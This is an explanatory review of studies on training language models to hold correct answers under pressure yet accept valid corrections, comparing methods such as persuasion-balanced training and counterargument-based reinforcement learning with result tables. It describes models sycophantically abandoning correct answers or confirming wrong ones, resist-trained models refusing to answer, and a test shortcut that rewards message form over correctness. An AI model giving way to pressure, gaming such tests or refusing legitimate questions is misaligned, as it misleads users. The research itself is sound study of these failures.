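*Resist and Update* (2026) reports an extreme case of stubbornness in a model fine-tuned only to resist pressure. The model resisted every time in tests with three kinds of unseen wording, but when it received real evidence against its answer, it updated only 1% of the time. Resisting pressure in new wordings is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to judge objections.

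*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a milder version of the problem. In 1,000 cases where the model's first answer was wrong, a simulated user tentatively suggested the correct one. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with SMART, the paper's reinforcement-learning method, accepted 64.8% to 79.6% while resisting false suggestions well. Models prompted to reason step by step also accepted many corrections but resisted false suggestions poorly.

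*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on examples about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. These models also learned to confirm wrong answers. The user didn't dispute anything in these examples, but a model that saw only justified objections would similarly learn to accept unjustified ones.

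Ma and colleagues trained models to resist pressure, to correct themselves when given evidence, or to do both. After training only against pressure, Llama-3.1-8B broke correct answers on a fact-checking dataset 32.9 points less often, but it fixed wrong answers about 50 points less often when given evidence. After training only on evidence, the same model fixed wrong answers on algebra problems 15.0 points more often, but it broke correct ones 11.7 points more often under pressure.

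One-sided training can improve both rates, as training against pressure did for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. Training on both sides failed to improve the two rates together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Ma and colleagues' tests also leave a shortcut. They measured resistance with unsupported objections to correct answers, and updating with genuine evidence against wrong ones. A model could do well on both by keeping its answer when asked "Are you sure?" and changing it when shown a reference note. It wouldn't need to check whether the note was right, so a misleading note might make it abandon a correct answer. Training can remove this shortcut by making the form of a message unrelated to its correctness, as Xu and colleagues did by choosing the tone of each comment at random.

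Changing a model's internal activations can also prevent good revisions along with bad ones. Lee pushed Qwen3-4B's activations toward those associated with keeping an answer. This reduced the break rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the fix rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built training examples from conversations between two models about trivia questions. The models first answered independently, because they tended to agree if one saw the other's answer. They then talked for up to four turns in total. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, some meant to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility, and others to accept or resist persuasion. Each reply started a new branch of the conversation.

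The researchers then scored every reply:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all direct replies to it.

Suppose a model keeps a correct answer, and two direct replies to it, which end their branches, also give the correct answer. The model's reply scores 3. An alternative reply that gives in and leads only to wrong answers scores 0. The two replies then form a training example in which the first is preferred. When the original answer is wrong, the preferred reply is usually the one that accepts the correction.

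Examples of resistance were more common than examples of acceptance, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two. They fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They call the method persuasion-balanced training (PBT). For comparison, they trained other models only to resist or only to accept.

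The test set was half attempts to talk the model out of a correct answer and half attempts to correct a wrong one.

| Model and training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PBT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
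| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, PBT | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

On both Llama models, PBT increased the share of correct answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed. On Mistral-7B, it doubled the share of correct answers kept, but the share of wrong answers fixed fell by six percentage points. Training models only to resist persuasion made them fix far fewer wrong answers, and on the 70B model it didn't even protect correct ones. Results varied widely between those runs, and in some of them the model had learned to refuse to answer.

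PBT seems to teach a model to choose the answer it finds more plausible. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the 8B model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave the two answers. Including how confident either side sounded did not significantly improve the predictions. This rule makes sense for trivia, where a model may recognize a correct answer that it failed to produce. It may work less well when a wrong answer looks plausible and the model has to find the flaw in an argument.

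### Rewarding the right answer after an argument

Abbasloo and Cheng's more recent method uses reinforcement learning on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The model answers, argues against its answer, and then gives a final one. It argues against both correct and wrong answers, and the argument may propose a right or a wrong alternative, so the model can't earn the highest reward by always keeping its answer or always changing it.

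Besides rewarding correct answers and accurate judgments of the counterargument, the method subtracts 0.5 for abandoning a correct first answer. It also subtracts 0.5 for ending with a wrong answer when the first was wrong and the counterargument proposed the right one. Suppose the two proposed answers differ, the first is correct with probability p and the other with probability q. Ignoring the parts of the reward that don't depend on the final choice, the average rewards are

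keeping the first answer: p − 0.5q

accepting the other answer: q − 0.5p

Keeping the first answer earns more if and only if p is greater than q, so these penalties favor neither keeping the answer nor accepting the challenge. If the penalty for refusing a valid challenge rises from 0.5 to 2, the model should keep its answer only when p is more than twice q. In two training runs with that change, the share of correct answers the model kept against wrong challenges fell by 5.3 points, and the share of valid challenges it accepted rose by 6.5 points.

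In a comparison using one training run per reward, rewarding only the first answer led to 60.6% accuracy after the challenge. Adding a plain reward for the final answer raised this to 68.2%, and the full method reached 72.2%. A version that kept the penalties but didn't require the model to judge the counterargument reached only 59.9%. Requiring a judgment may therefore matter more than penalizing the two kinds of mistake, although single runs are weak evidence.

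### Does practice at self-revision carry over?

Abbasloo and Cheng trained the same two base models on the same questions with several other methods, including SCoRe, Revise-RL and Verify-RL. Revise-RL rewarded the answer a model gave after a neutral review and penalized changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Verify-RL had the model judge its own answer before revising it. Abbasloo and Cheng then asked each model 327 questions and challenged its answers with counterarguments from 17 sources, most of them other models.

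In the table, "kept" is the share of correct answers that the model kept after a wrong challenge, and "fixed" is the share of wrong answers that it corrected after a correct challenge. Final accuracy covers all questions.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, kept | Qwen3-8B, fixed | Qwen3-8B, final accuracy | Gemma-2 9B, kept | Gemma-2 9B, fixed | Gemma-2 9B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
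| Single answers | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.2% | 21.1% | 92.8% | 51.0% |
| Revise-RL | 48.5% | 86.3% | 62.7% | 23.4% | 93.2% | 52.9% |
| Verify-RL | 49.6% | 86.3% | 64.1% | 26.4% | 92.1% | 53.3% |
| SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Arguing against itself | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

None of the self-revision methods made Qwen better at keeping correct answers. SCoRe helped Gemma slightly, but the model still abandoned 71% of its correct answers when the challenge was wrong. SCoRe did better when each model faced its own counterargument, but that comparison also depended on the quality of the counterarguments. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and the same outside challenges on nine benchmarks, SCoRe's final accuracy was within 1.4 points of the untrained model's.

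This is probably because self-revision never requires a model to evaluate someone else's argument. The model can learn when to redo its own work and still treat a user's step-by-step argument for a different answer as a correction.

The model trained to argue against itself kept far more correct answers, but it also rejected many more valid corrections, so the training helps only if the user is wrong often enough. In disputes where exactly one side is right, the rates in the table imply that the trained Qwen model does better than the untrained one only if the model is right at least about 46% of the time. For Gemma, the figure is about 37%. In one test where the challenger was GPT-5.6-sol, which was usually right, training lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%.

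However, the method did more than make the models keep their first answers more often. With the same first answers and challenges for every model, the average of the "kept" and "fixed" rates rose by 5.1 points for Qwen and 17.2 for Gemma. Telling the untrained models to keep their first answers unless the objection was convincing did not produce the same balance between keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones.

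### New wordings, false arguments and longer disputes

PBT also helped Llama-3.1-70B resist a fixed objection from outside its training conversations. When a simulated user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% without PBT but stayed at about 73% with it. Laban and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned Mistral-7B on artificial disputes, which reduced its loss of accuracy by about 60%.

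PBT also helped when an adversary made plausible, logical arguments for misinformation over several rounds. The 70B model adopted the false claim 22.7% of the time after PBT, compared with 60.8% before. The model trained only to resist did better, at 15.1%, because the test contained no valid corrections.

Abbasloo and Cheng's method helped against challenges from nearly all the outside models, though training had used only the model's own objections. With challenges from Gemini-3.8-flash, Qwen's final accuracy was 50.6% without training and 72.8% with it. To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, the researchers also trained Qwen against a fixed message that vaguely criticized its reasoning. Across nine benchmarks, this raised accuracy after a challenge by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method, which used arguments that proposed an answer. The vague message also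 gave the model no valid challenges to accept, which may account for part of the difference.

The improvement lasted through three rounds of challenge. Qwen gave the correct answer in all three rounds on 70.0% of questions, compared with 50.2% before training and 52.9% after SCoRe. For Gemma, the figures were 48.1%, 6.5% and 26.0%. In this test, each model wrote the challenges to its own answers, so a persistent outside opponent could be harder to resist.

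All these challengers were programs or other models. Abbasloo and Cheng also told the model to assess each objection before answering, which real users rarely do. They don't report how well their method works without that instruction. No direct test with human users has yet shown whether training on neutral self-revision makes a model less likely to give up a correct answer.
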